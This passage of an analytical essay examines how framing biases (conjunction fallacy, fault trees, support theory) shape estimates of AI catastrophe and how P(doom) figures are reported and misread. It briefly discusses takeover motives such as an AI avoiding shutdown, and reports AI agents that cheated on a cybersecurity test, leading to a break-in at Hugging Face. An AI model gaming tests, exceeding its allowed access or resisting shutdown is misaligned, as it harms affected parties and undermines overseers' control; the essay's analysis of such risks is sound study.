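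That July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% to a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. Another group gave 0.47%, more than three times as much, to the more detailed forecast of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations.

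No forecaster contradicted himself, because each judged only one version. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which one was wrong. Reading about an invasion may have made the second group too confident, or the first group may have failed to think of Poland, which was then under martial law. Someone who gave the invasion a 1% chance, and a break in relations a 47% chance if it happened, would be right to give 0.47% to both events. That person should then give at least 0.47% to a break in relations from any cause.

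Tversky and Kahneman suggest one reason why the pair seemed so likely. It is easier to judge how probable an effect is *given* its cause than how probable the two are together, and people's higher answer to the first question raises their answer to the second. Readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* can likewise overestimate the probability that someone builds superintelligence and everyone dies, because they are influenced by their probability that everyone dies if someone builds it.

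A motive can have the same effect as a cause. In another experiment, 171 students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a Mr. P., a businessman with a conviction for smuggling. Half of them saw the claim that he had killed one of his employees, and 23% of this group thought it more likely than the claim that he was a drug addict. The rest saw the claim that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police, and 50% of them thought it more likely than drug addiction, even though the longer claim excludes murders for any other reason. Tversky and Kahneman concluded from several similar problems that a motive has this effect when it is plausible but people would not think of it unprompted.

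Stories about AI takeover usually supply such a motive. Many people can't see why a machine would want to kill anyone, so "AI kills everyone" sounds absurd to them, while "AI kills everyone because people might switch it off" sounds more reasonable. Readers who had never thought of that motive have good reason to raise the probability of the short claim, but never to think the long claim more probable than the short one.

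Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for showing that something could happen, but could be highly misleading as the main way of judging probability. Besides encouraging the conjunction fallacy, scenarios make an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. This bias can make people too optimistic about AI as well as too pessimistic. A developer's plan to test a model, fix what it finds and release the model gradually is also a series of likely steps, so people can overestimate its chance of success.

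### The dispute over wording

Critics of the Linda experiment thought that many participants had reasoned well but understood the question differently than intended. Participants may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist, because another option was "bank teller and active in the feminist movement". "Probable" can also mean something like "plausible" in everyday speech. On this view, the answers are better evidence of how people interpret conversation than of how they handle probability.

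Tversky and Kahneman had tested some of these possibilities. When they reworded the shorter statement to make clear that Linda might or might not be a feminist, 57% of 75 students still rated the longer one as more probable. When they asked 60 students which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% chose the longer one. Both figures are well below the original 85%, so wording probably explains part of that result, but a majority still made the error.

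Another test used neither the word "probable" nor the word "and". Students bet on a sequence of results from a die with four green faces and two red ones. The die would be rolled 20 times, and they would win $25 if their sequence appeared. One choice was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the beginning. The longer sequence can't appear unless the shorter one does, but 65% of the 125 students playing for real money chose the longer one, apparently because its mix of colors looked more like what the die would produce.

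The format of a question can greatly affect how people answer it. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate how many men in a British Columbia health survey had had a heart attack, and how many both were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Some students answered in percentages, others in numbers of men out of 100. Some also had to estimate how many men were over 55 before they gave the combined figure. The table shows how many students gave a higher estimate for the combined group than for all men who had had a heart attack.

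| | Only the two questions | Also asked how many were over 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% | 31% |
| Men out of 100 | 25% | 11% |

Both changes to the question helped. Tversky and Kahneman thought that counting people makes it easier to picture one group inside another, while their critics thought that counts make the question clearer. Neither version used the word "probable", so that word can't explain this particular difference.

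This remedy is harder to use on AI. The men in the survey belonged to a real group that someone could count, but to answer "in how many of 100 possible futures does AI cause a catastrophe?" people have to count futures they imagine. The other change, asking about each part before the whole, is easy to copy, and Carlsmith's list of premises already does this.

The wording dispute also has less bearing on the forecasters in Istanbul. Those who judged the suspension of relations never saw the version with Poland, so they had no reason to read their question as "a suspension without an invasion". People usually meet AI arguments one at a time too, so an expert who reads a takeover scenario doesn't have the bare claim of a takeover to compare it with. Tversky and Kahneman found that statistical training made little difference when people saw only one version.

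### Causes missing from a list

A list can mislead by leaving things out. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment the three had published two years earlier about cars that won't start. They gave college students a fault tree with six main causes, each broken down into details, and a seventh category called "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged in each category. Other students got a tree with three of the six main causes removed, and a reminder that the remaining ones probably didn't cover every possibility.

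The experimenters later repeated the task with car mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. These are the average answers, as percentages of all starting failures:

| Cause | Students, full tree | Students, cut tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, cut tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26 | 43 | 41 | 48 |
| Fuel system | 19 | 31 | 10 | 23 |
| Engine | 8 | 12 | 5 | 7 |
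| Starting system, ignition and mischief | 39 | not shown | 38 | not shown |
| All other problems | 8 | 14 | 6 | 22 |

Removing a branch from the diagram doesn't change how often cars fail for that reason, so the failures that students had attributed to the starting system, the ignition and mischief should all have moved to "other", raising it from 8% to 47%. It rose only to 14%, and the rest went to the causes still shown in the diagram. For the mechanics, "other" should have risen to 44%, but it reached only 22%.

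Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omission as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other" and the students only about 16%. But the comparison is rough, because only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the cut one. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports the same pattern in a later experiment, where people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't fully allow for the missing branches.

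Russo and Kolzow tested three possible explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994). People may not think of causes the tree doesn't show. They may be unsure which category a problem belongs in. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important causes. Trust would make the error more forgivable, since it is often sensible to assume that an expert's list covers the main points. It would also make an incomplete list more dangerous when it comes from a respected author.

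In a further study by Slovic and colleagues, people who saw a fault tree with branches removed gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start than people who saw the full tree. Someone who works through Carlsmith's six premises or the blogger's five safeguards is likewise looking at one branch of a larger tree. Both writers say that catastrophe could also happen in other ways, but the fault-tree experiments suggest that saying so won't make readers allow enough for them when estimating the total risk.

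### Describing an event by its parts

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general explanation for results like these. They proposed that people attach probabilities to *descriptions* of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of *support*, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

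P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for B. Naming the parts of A tends to increase its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes familiar ones more prominent. "Death from heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" therefore seems more probable than "death from a natural cause", though the two mean the same thing. Naming the parts of B has the opposite effect on A.

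Participants might take the mention of heart disease as a hint that it is common. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples had that many children. People had no reason to take the digit as a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100 percent.

An experiment with 32 men experienced in planning searches for missing people found a similar effect. Those who first considered five ways a lost person might have left the search area gave a higher probability that the person was outside it than those who first considered ways the person might still be inside.

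*Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) discusses how people who judge one possibility among many lump the rest together, which makes the rest seem to have less support than they would if considered one by one. A reader of a detailed takeover story weighs it against "everything else that could happen", which includes many different futures in which people survive.

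But naming the parts doesn't always raise the estimate. In another experiment, students gave a lower probability to death from natural causes when the description singled out causes that seemed unlikely. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often rate "A or B" as less likely than one of the two alone. They showed that participants weren't misreading "or" as "one or the other, but not both". The answers looked more like averages. Someone who gives one route to catastrophe a 30% chance and another a 2% chance should give at least 30% to catastrophe by either route, but averaging the two would give 16%.

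The theory also implies that when there are only two possibilities, the probabilities people give them add up to 1. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below 1. So if people in a survey give AI catastrophe a 10% chance, similar people might not give avoiding it a 90% chance.

### Predictions for arguments about AI

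None of these experiments used an argument about AI. Participants judged cars, patients, strangers and bets, and the forecasts covered only the following year. Nobody was trying to persuade the participants, whereas readers of an argument about AI may resist if they suspect that someone is trying to persuade them. The results therefore suggest how people might respond to the different forms of argument about AI, but they don't measure those responses.

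A vivid takeover story, such as the one about Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, probably makes catastrophe seem more likely. The evidence from forecasters is indirect, because they judged the scenario they had read, while an author who tells a takeover story wants to change what readers think about catastrophe by *any* route. The fault-tree result is more relevant, since people who saw more causes thought failure more likely overall. A reader can check for the conjunction fallacy by giving one probability to the events in the story and another to AI catastrophe in general. If the first is higher, at least one of them has to change, because the story is only one way catastrophe could happen.

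A bare chain of steps could raise or lower readers' belief in catastrophe. Bar-Hillel's results suggest that readers who take it in as a story, with each step leading naturally to the next, will probably overestimate its probability. Readers who have to write a number beside each step and multiply may end up much lower, because multiplying corrects their tendency to judge the whole by its parts and each step draws attention to a way the catastrophe might not happen. Yudkowsky warned that the result can be too low if they give every step a middling probability. Carlsmith's report could therefore alarm someone who only reads it but reassure someone who fills in the numbers. The prediction about multiplying is less secure than the one about stories, because none of these experiments asked people to multiply conditional probabilities.

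A list of routes to catastrophe should make readers think catastrophe is more likely, provided the routes seem plausible. If a writer adds far-fetched ones, readers may average them with the rest and end up less worried than after a shorter list.

Bar-Hillel's result and support theory can both hold for the same list of causes, because they use different comparisons. Bar-Hillel found that people underrate an event with many possible causes, compared with what the probabilities of those causes imply. Support theory says that people give the event a higher probability when its causes are named than when they are not. Suppose a reader gives AI catastrophe a 5% chance when asked about it in general. She then reads about five independent routes to it, gives each a 10% chance, and raises her overall estimate to 20%. That is four times her first estimate, as support theory would predict, but still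 below the 41% implied by her estimates for the five routes, as Bar-Hillel found.

By De Morgan's laws, a writer can describe the same situation as a chain of steps that must all happen or as a list of ways the chain could break. Bar-Hillel's result predicts that both versions will bias people in the same direction. If catastrophe needs every step in Carlsmith's chain, people will tend to overrate catastrophe when they see the steps and underrate survival when they see the ways the chain could break. If survival needs every item on Soares's list, they will tend to overrate survival and underrate ruin. Under support theory, the wording can matter too, so fifteen things that could go wrong may worry people more than fifteen things that must go right, even when the items are the same.

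The same reasoning applies to lists of safeguards. Suppose a reader's support is 1 for catastrophe and 4 for no catastrophe, so she estimates the chance of catastrophe at 1/5, or 20%. If reading a list of routes to catastrophe doubles its support, her estimate rises to 2/6, or 33%. If she instead reads a list of safeguards that doubles the support for no catastrophe, her estimate falls to 1/9, or 11%. Reading both lists brings it back to 2/10, or 20%. If she had already taken every item on both lists into account, none of these changes would reflect new evidence, and her estimate would depend on which list she read.

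## What a single probability of doom conveys and conceals

Most people hear the probability of AI catastrophe as a single number, not broken down by stage or route. AI researchers call such a number P(doom), short for "probability of doom". According to the encyclopedia entry *P(doom)*, the term began as an inside joke among researchers and became widely known in 2023, and people who give a figure don't all mean the same outcome.

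One such figure reached a very large audience in September 2026. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after a total of three years there and at OpenAI. In a thread on X, Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, soon backed him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the reply: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

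Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. A week later, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the speed of AI development. Many people suspected the companies of hype, but Green answered in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (2026) that mathematicians could see the reasons for worry independently.

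The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, thought that working in the industry made people less reliable commentators. The writer Andrew Doyle found it hard to understand experts who knew they were creating the conditions for Armageddon and carried on.

### In the laboratory and on the airplane

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* attributed the alarm to a difference in how people use numbers. Inside a laboratory, a 10% probability of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but people outside hear a safety warning, and almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Axios imagined Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe,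 and that Boeing still didn't know how to make it safe.

A 10% chance of catastrophe is no safer when the estimate is uncertain. For example, suppose one airplane design has crashed on 100 of its 1,000 flights, and another has never flown. The second design's engineers think there is an 80% chance that it will never crash and a 20% chance that it has a flaw that would crash half its flights. Either plane has a 10% chance of crashing on its next flight, so a sensible passenger would refuse to board both.

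New evidence would change the estimate much more for one design than for the other. Five more safe flights would hardly change the figure for the first plane. For the second plane, five safe flights would cut the figure to about 0.4%, while a crash on its first flight would raise it to 50%. If Hubinger's 10% is like the figure for the second plane, the public was right to find it alarming, but might not have realized how much a few good experiments could change it. Extinction can't be observed over repeated trials, so the evidence would have to come from studying AI systems and smaller accidents.

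Coxon offers an answer to Doyle's puzzle in his thread. He says people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. Someone who works there might think the risk is 10% if her company stays in the race and 12% if it leaves. She can then believe in a 10% risk and keep working without contradicting herself. If Coxon is right, her mistake is to compare only those two options. An agreement among the companies to slow down might cut the risk to 4%. Readers can't learn from her P(doom) of 10% what she thinks of that option, or what difference her own choice would make.

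### Which event, by when, and on what assumptions

Hubinger specified that he meant the death of all humans, but many people who give a probability of doom don't define the event. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". *Stop trusting the extinction math*, by the journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), defines P(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction but lists Amodei's as 10–25%, even though things could go really badly without everyone dying. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, mocks the phrase in his title, which he takes from another researcher, and asks what outcomes are as bad as extinction. Many people who worry about AI would say a permanent loss of control is as bad, but the superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises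 mostly weren't convinced.

For some warnings, the probability of doom depends heavily on which event counts as doom. Paul Christiano, once head of alignment at OpenAI, expects that people will permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment, and says that most people could then die. A reader who counts loss of control as doom can infer a conditional probability of more than half. But the warning gives no probability of extinction, because Christiano says that most people could die, not all, and doesn't say how likely that is.

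The dates attached to these predictions changed as people repeated them. Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade", which was about four years away. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs until September 2036. Shendruk quotes Hubinger, then restates the prediction as a greater than 10% chance by 2030. The same date appears in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). Brown (2026) uses "within the decade" in the television report *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, which could mean either period.

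If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would imply about a 4.4% chance by the end of 2030. Hubinger's view probably implies less, because most of the danger would come in the later years. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, he considers present models low-risk and worries about a superintelligence that would emerge once AI can improve itself.

Other estimates have no deadline. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, sees "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI (Irving, 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). That sentence gives no deadline, so he and Hubinger might agree about the next ten years and differ only about what comes later. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes two estimates by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton: a 10%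 chance of extinction within 20 years, and a risk of "more than 50%" with no time limit. Hinton may have changed his mind, been thinking of a longer period, or given his own impression in one case and taken other people's opinions into account in the other.

News reports can also add or drop an estimate's conditions. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reported Hubinger's estimate as 10% "without proper safeguards". The sentences that Stanciuc quotes contain no such condition, and they give 10% as a minimum. The added condition could halve the overall risk that the estimate implies. If proper safeguards would remove the danger entirely, and the world has an even chance of adopting them, a 10% risk without safeguards is a 5% risk overall.

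*Will AI Kill Us All?* (LaBossiere, 2026) quotes Coxon as telling the BBC that there is a "strong chance" we could all die in the immediate future if we don't slow down. This estimate is conditional, so a listener who is confident that governments and companies will slow down can accept it and still think the overall risk is small.

A single probability also depends on whether the person giving it expects to be heeded. People give warnings to change what happens, so the more they expect a warning to work, the lower the probability of catastrophe they should report. Consider a researcher who thinks catastrophe has a 40% chance if governments do nothing and a 5% chance if they act. If she is sure they will ignore her, she should put the overall risk at 40%. If she is 80% sure that her warning will make them act, she should put it at 12% (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05).

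### The same beliefs, different numbers

Priya and Jonas, two invented researchers, agree about everything to do with AI:

- Someone will build superintelligence by 2036 with probability 0.3, and by 2100 with probability 0.8.
- If someone builds it, people will soon lose control of it permanently with probability 0.5.
- If people lose control, everyone will soon die with probability 0.4.

A journalist asks Priya and Jonas for their P(doom). Priya takes this to mean the chance that AI kills everyone by 2036, and answers 6% (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4). Jonas takes it to mean the chance that humanity permanently loses control if someone builds superintelligence, and answers 50%. The journalist reports that experts are deeply divided, but Priya and Jonas answered different questions.

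They could have given other answers without changing their minds about anything:

| | By 2036 | By 2100 | If someone builds superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 6% | 16% | 20% |
| Humanity permanently loses control | 15% | 40% | 50% |

Assumptions about government policy could add more columns. If their 0.8 allows for the chance of a ban, and would be 0.95 without one, the chance of losing control by 2100 rises from 40% to about 48% assuming governments don't intervene.

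None of these answers shows how firmly the two hold their beliefs. Priya may have studied the subject for ten years, while Jonas may have made up his mind in a few minutes. Irving, by contrast, claims no precision for his 50%, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), and offers it to show that some of the most basic debates about AI remain unsettled.

### The case against giving a number

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' predictions were often too vague to check. Tetlock's remedy was to tie each forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. Harford notes that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is that everyone will die.

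Tetlock is now part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of disasters of different sizes, from one that kills a thousand people to one that kills a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller disasters and may learn something about the larger ones from them. The forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

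Those figures contradict Hubinger's. If AI kills everyone by 2036, it will also have killed a billion people by 2050, so nobody can consistently give the first event more than 10% and the second less than 5%. Readers can see the contradiction only because both sides stated an event and a date.

Harford also doubts that an accurate number would be much use. He retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about what kind of machines would supply it, such as laptops and game consoles. Even a perfect forecast might not have helped them. Similarly, even a correct P(doom) wouldn't help a government decide whether to guard against engineered viruses or restrict the training of new models. Harford wants serious conversations about regulating AI, including how to stop it from killing everyone,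 but questions whether trading estimates is a good way to start them. People also make predictions as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation.

Shendruk is harsher, calling P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Rain forecasts draw on physics and centuries of records, and estimates of the odds of dying in a plane crash draw on a hundred years of safety data, but AI has never caused an extinction. She argues that when a famous expert gives a figure, people are trusting the expert's reputation and not a method, and that averaging many experts' guesses only produces another guess. She also thinks the subject distracts people from the harm AI is already doing, and cites a database of more than 1,600 incidents.

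She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They write that forecasters "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's.

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the engineer Jake Gold (2026) accepts that credences can help people compare and update their beliefs, but he objects to giving them to the public. When people hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science, he argues, most assume that expertise and evidence support it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists could study infected populations, earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology, but nobody has comparable evidence for AI extinction. Gold thinks researchers should warn the public by explaining how things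 could go wrong, without giving a number.

These are good reasons not to treat 10% as a measurement, but they don't show that the risk is low, because they apply to an estimate of 0.01% too. Shendruk adds that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have been wrong every time. That record provides very little evidence about AI, because the predictions involved other causes and no one would be left to record a correct one.

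An estimate based on real data can still mislead if the data describe a different risk. A commenter on the essay *ai might kill everyone* reasoned that a typical mammal species lasts around a million years, which suggests an extinction risk of about one in 100,000 over any ten years. The commenter put humanity's own risk at about one in ten million. The starting figure comes from species that weren't building machines that might outthink them.

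### The case for giving one

People who refuse to name a probability still make choices that depend on one. Suppose a safety program would cost $100 billion and remove a tenth of whatever risk there is that AI kills all 8 billion people. A government that normally spends up to $1 million to prevent one death should fund the program if the risk is above one in 8,000, because

1/8,000 × 1/10 × 8 billion = 100,000 deaths prevented on average, at $1 million each.

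If the government rejects the program as poor value for money, it is acting as though the risk is lower than that, even if no official has said so. It might have other reasons, such as doubt that the program would work, but then it can state those reasons.

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2026) similarly challenges colleagues who confidently dismiss the danger to say whether they think the risk is negligible or would ignore it even if it weren't. Calling the risk negligible is itself a judgment of probability, and ignoring a risk that isn't negligible needs a separate defense.

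Such decisions often don't require a precise figure. *ai might kill everyone* puts the probability of doom at only a few percent, reports that a philosopher its author admires puts it at about 30%, and holds that people should be doing more in either case. An estimate too rough to distinguish 3% from 30% can still justify the $100 billion program, since both are far above one in 8,000. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection matters more for policies that require very large sacrifices. Whether to halt AI research for decades, and give up the medicines it might produce, could well depend on whether the risk is 3% or 0.3%, and nobody can reliably tell those apart.

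Gold's alternative, a warning in words, has the opposite fault, because "possible" covers both one chance in a million and nine in ten. One listener may hear Coxon's "strong chance" as 20% and another as 80%, and they may never find out that they understood him differently. "AI could kill all humans" is true on Hubinger's estimate and on those of the AI forecasters in Tetlock's project, and the numbers showed that they disagree. Leaving out the number also wouldn't stop the public from assuming that Anthropic's head of alignment science has expert knowledge.

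A researcher can avoid most of these problems in a sentence or two. For example, they could write, "I think there is a 5% to 30% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036 if governments do nothing new. I haven't calculated this, and I would halve both numbers if we had a reliable test of a model's goals." This is harder to quote than ">10%", but a headline writer is much less likely to change the date by accident. It still doesn't give the reasons for the estimate. Readers can examine those only if the researcher sets them out, as Carlsmith did with his six premises.

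### Gowers and the question of what AI wants

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of an AI safety institute founded by the Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He had avoided the subject partly because he feared what he would feel obliged to do if he arrived at a high number. If he came to believe there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he asks, could he look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it?

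Gowers says at the start that he means extinction, but his arithmetic is ambiguous. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. That is correct if the risk falls by 0.1 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.9%. If it falls by 0.1% of its size, from 10% to 9.99%, the expected saving is about 800,000 lives.

Gowers is "far too uncertain" to argue for a particular level of worry. He wants to show readers who dismiss the danger that their first objections already have answers, and that they need replies to those answers. He had planned to build the essay around a paper by Tsimerman and Andrew Critch that classifies the ways AI might kill everyone. After reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he made the essay mainly a response to that book.

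His argument proceeds in steps. Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, summarizes it as a chain of three: AI has wants (W), it wants to kill us (K), and it is able to act on that want (A). In Cheung's formula,

P(doom) = P(W) × P(K|W) × P(A|K and W).

Gowers puts the first probability at "basically 100%". In an unreleased conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025, he had mainly argued against the danger by doubting that AI has wants. He now says an AI wants something if its behavior can reasonably be thought of as fulfilling an aim, whether or not it feels anything. As evidence he cites incidents such as one in July 2026, when OpenAI gave AI agents a cybersecurity test with many impossible tasks. The agents kept looking for ways to cheat, and the episode led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

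Gowers's definition of "wants" makes the first step easy to accept, but it makes the second less probable. Suppose a reader used to think of "wants" as lasting goals of an AI's own, and gave the three steps probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which multiply to 3%. If she adopts Gowers's definition, raises the first number to 1 and leaves the others alone, the product rises to 15%. But a chatbot that only tries to please its user also has wants in Gowers's sense, so she can't keep 0.3 for the second step. If only an AI with lasting goals would ever want to kill us, the second number falls to 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and the product is still 3%. Adopting a new definition shouldn't change her estimate, but the July incident should if it persuades her that AI systems have lasting goals more often than she thought.

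The second step, taken literally, also leaves out an AI that kills people only as a side effect and an obedient AI that someone orders to commit mass murder. Unless "wants to kill us" covers both, the product of the three numbers is only a lower bound on the probability of doom.

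## How AI researchers and the public respond to these arguments

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which one group gets the case for AI catastrophe as premises and a conclusion, another gets the same case as steps with probabilities, and researchers measure how much each group changes its mind. Two searches found none, but the second was brief and left out psychology preprints, so such an experiment may exist. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) also notes that comparatively little work has examined how structured arguments about AI risk change audiences' beliefs.

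The evidence is indirect. In some studies, people read or heard arguments about AI, but those arguments differed in topic, author and length as well as in form. The rest of the evidence comes from experiments on how people respond to uncertainty in ordinary forecasts and statistics. The alarm of September 2026 can't show the effect of an argument's form either, because people were reacting to a resignation, a number and heavy news coverage at the same time.

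### Compellingness, trust and belief change

These studies measure three responses that are easy to confuse. *Compellingness* is how good an argument seems to someone. *Trust* is how honest, competent or reliable they think the author is, or how reliable they think the author's number is. *Belief change* is the difference between their estimates before and after the argument.

Suppose Nora gives AI catastrophe a 30% chance. She reads Dung's argument, thinks it is the best she has seen, and stays at 30% because she already accepted most of it. Her brother starts at 1%. He finds the argument weak and distrusts its author, but he hadn't known that companies are trying to build AI that makes its own plans, so he moves to 3%. If a survey measured only whether readers found the argument compelling, its results would suggest that the argument had persuaded Nora and not her brother, when only his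 estimate changed.

The most important evidence of whether a form of argument misleads people is how it changes their beliefs. But a large change doesn't show that they were misled, because they may have changed their minds for good reasons.

### What AI researchers made of the arguments

In a 2022 pilot study, about 28 machine learning researchers, chosen at random from authors at three leading conferences, rated eight introductions to AI safety. They scored each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it, and how informative it was. A series of posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt came first overall. The first 37 minutes of a talk by Carlsmith, based on his report, came last.

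Carlsmith's argument both lists premises and multiplies probabilities, so its low rating is not evidence for one framing over the other. Several other things could explain the rating. Carlsmith is a philosopher, and participants wanted to hear from AI researchers. His talk was long, and it was about existential risk, which some of the more popular introductions barely emphasized. Participants also followed a set order, which may have affected the ratings.

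Their written complaints are more informative than the ranking. They disliked philosophical approaches and appeals to fear, wanted realism instead of speculation, and asked for empirical evidence. The request for evidence is similar to Barnett and colleagues' objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Rearranging the same premises would not provide that evidence.

The pilot study measured how compelling participants found the arguments, but not whether their estimates of the risk had changed. A larger project came closer to measuring that. In early 2022, an interviewer asked 97 AI researchers what they thought of two arguments. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and the other was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. The researchers were split on both. Skeptics often said that developers would catch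 problems in testing, choose an AI's objective so that the problem never arose, or have people or other AI systems monitor it.

Five or six months later, 51% of participants said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work because of it. These figures suggest that a long conversation can influence experts. They don't show how much anyone's estimate changed or in which direction, and some participants may have wanted to please an interviewer they liked.

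Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested short texts. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, read a passage that a computer had picked at random, and rated the statements again. There were four passages:

- The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarized the worry about alignment.
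- Bill Joy warned about several dangerous technologies.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, described a vivid scenario set in the near future.
- An article from *Wired* about blocking malicious uses of AI served as a baseline, because it mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four passages had similar effects. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage if the groups were equal in size, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect.

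Field also asked whether the passage was plausible and convincing. Russell's passage did best on that question but did not clearly change more minds than the others. One participant complained that a passage extrapolated naively from a graph. Another saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

Participants' answers before reading help explain why a single passage had so little effect. Forty-two percent agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, 37% that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% that people can always turn AI off if it behaves badly. Each belief conflicts with a different part of an argument like Dung's. Someone who trusts the off switch should reject P1, given Dung's strict definition of "capable", while someone who expects AI to have no goals should reject P4. A passage about alignment also gives readers little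 reason to stop believing that AGI is decades away. Yudkowsky had told Chalmers that everyone has a different set of objections, and these answers partly support his claim. Numbered premises are useful here because researchers can survey people about each one.

Field suspects that experts are often skeptical because they don't know the safety literature. Sixty-three percent of those surveyed had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and those who knew it better were somewhat less likely to think that people overstate the catastrophic risks. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), and the causation may run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. The sample also included safety researchers, who learn these terms at work. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, a good introduction should have changed more opinions,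 though a passage that takes under five minutes to read is a limited introduction.

### Eleven arguments, one of them about music

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes four polls in 2024 of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause human extinction or substantially disempower people. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

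Ten of the arguments were serious, and the group also published them as AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. Most are short lists of premises, much closer to the deductive framing than to the probabilistic one. The "second species" argument, for example, goes roughly like this. Humans dominate other animals mainly because they are better at thinking and cooperating. A species with greater abilities would dominate humans in the same way. AI will in effect be such a species, so AI will dominate humans.

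In early polling, each argument came with counterarguments. Beneath the "second species" argument, for example, participants could read that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't obviously dominate them. AI Impacts later removed the counterarguments, and the results changed direction:

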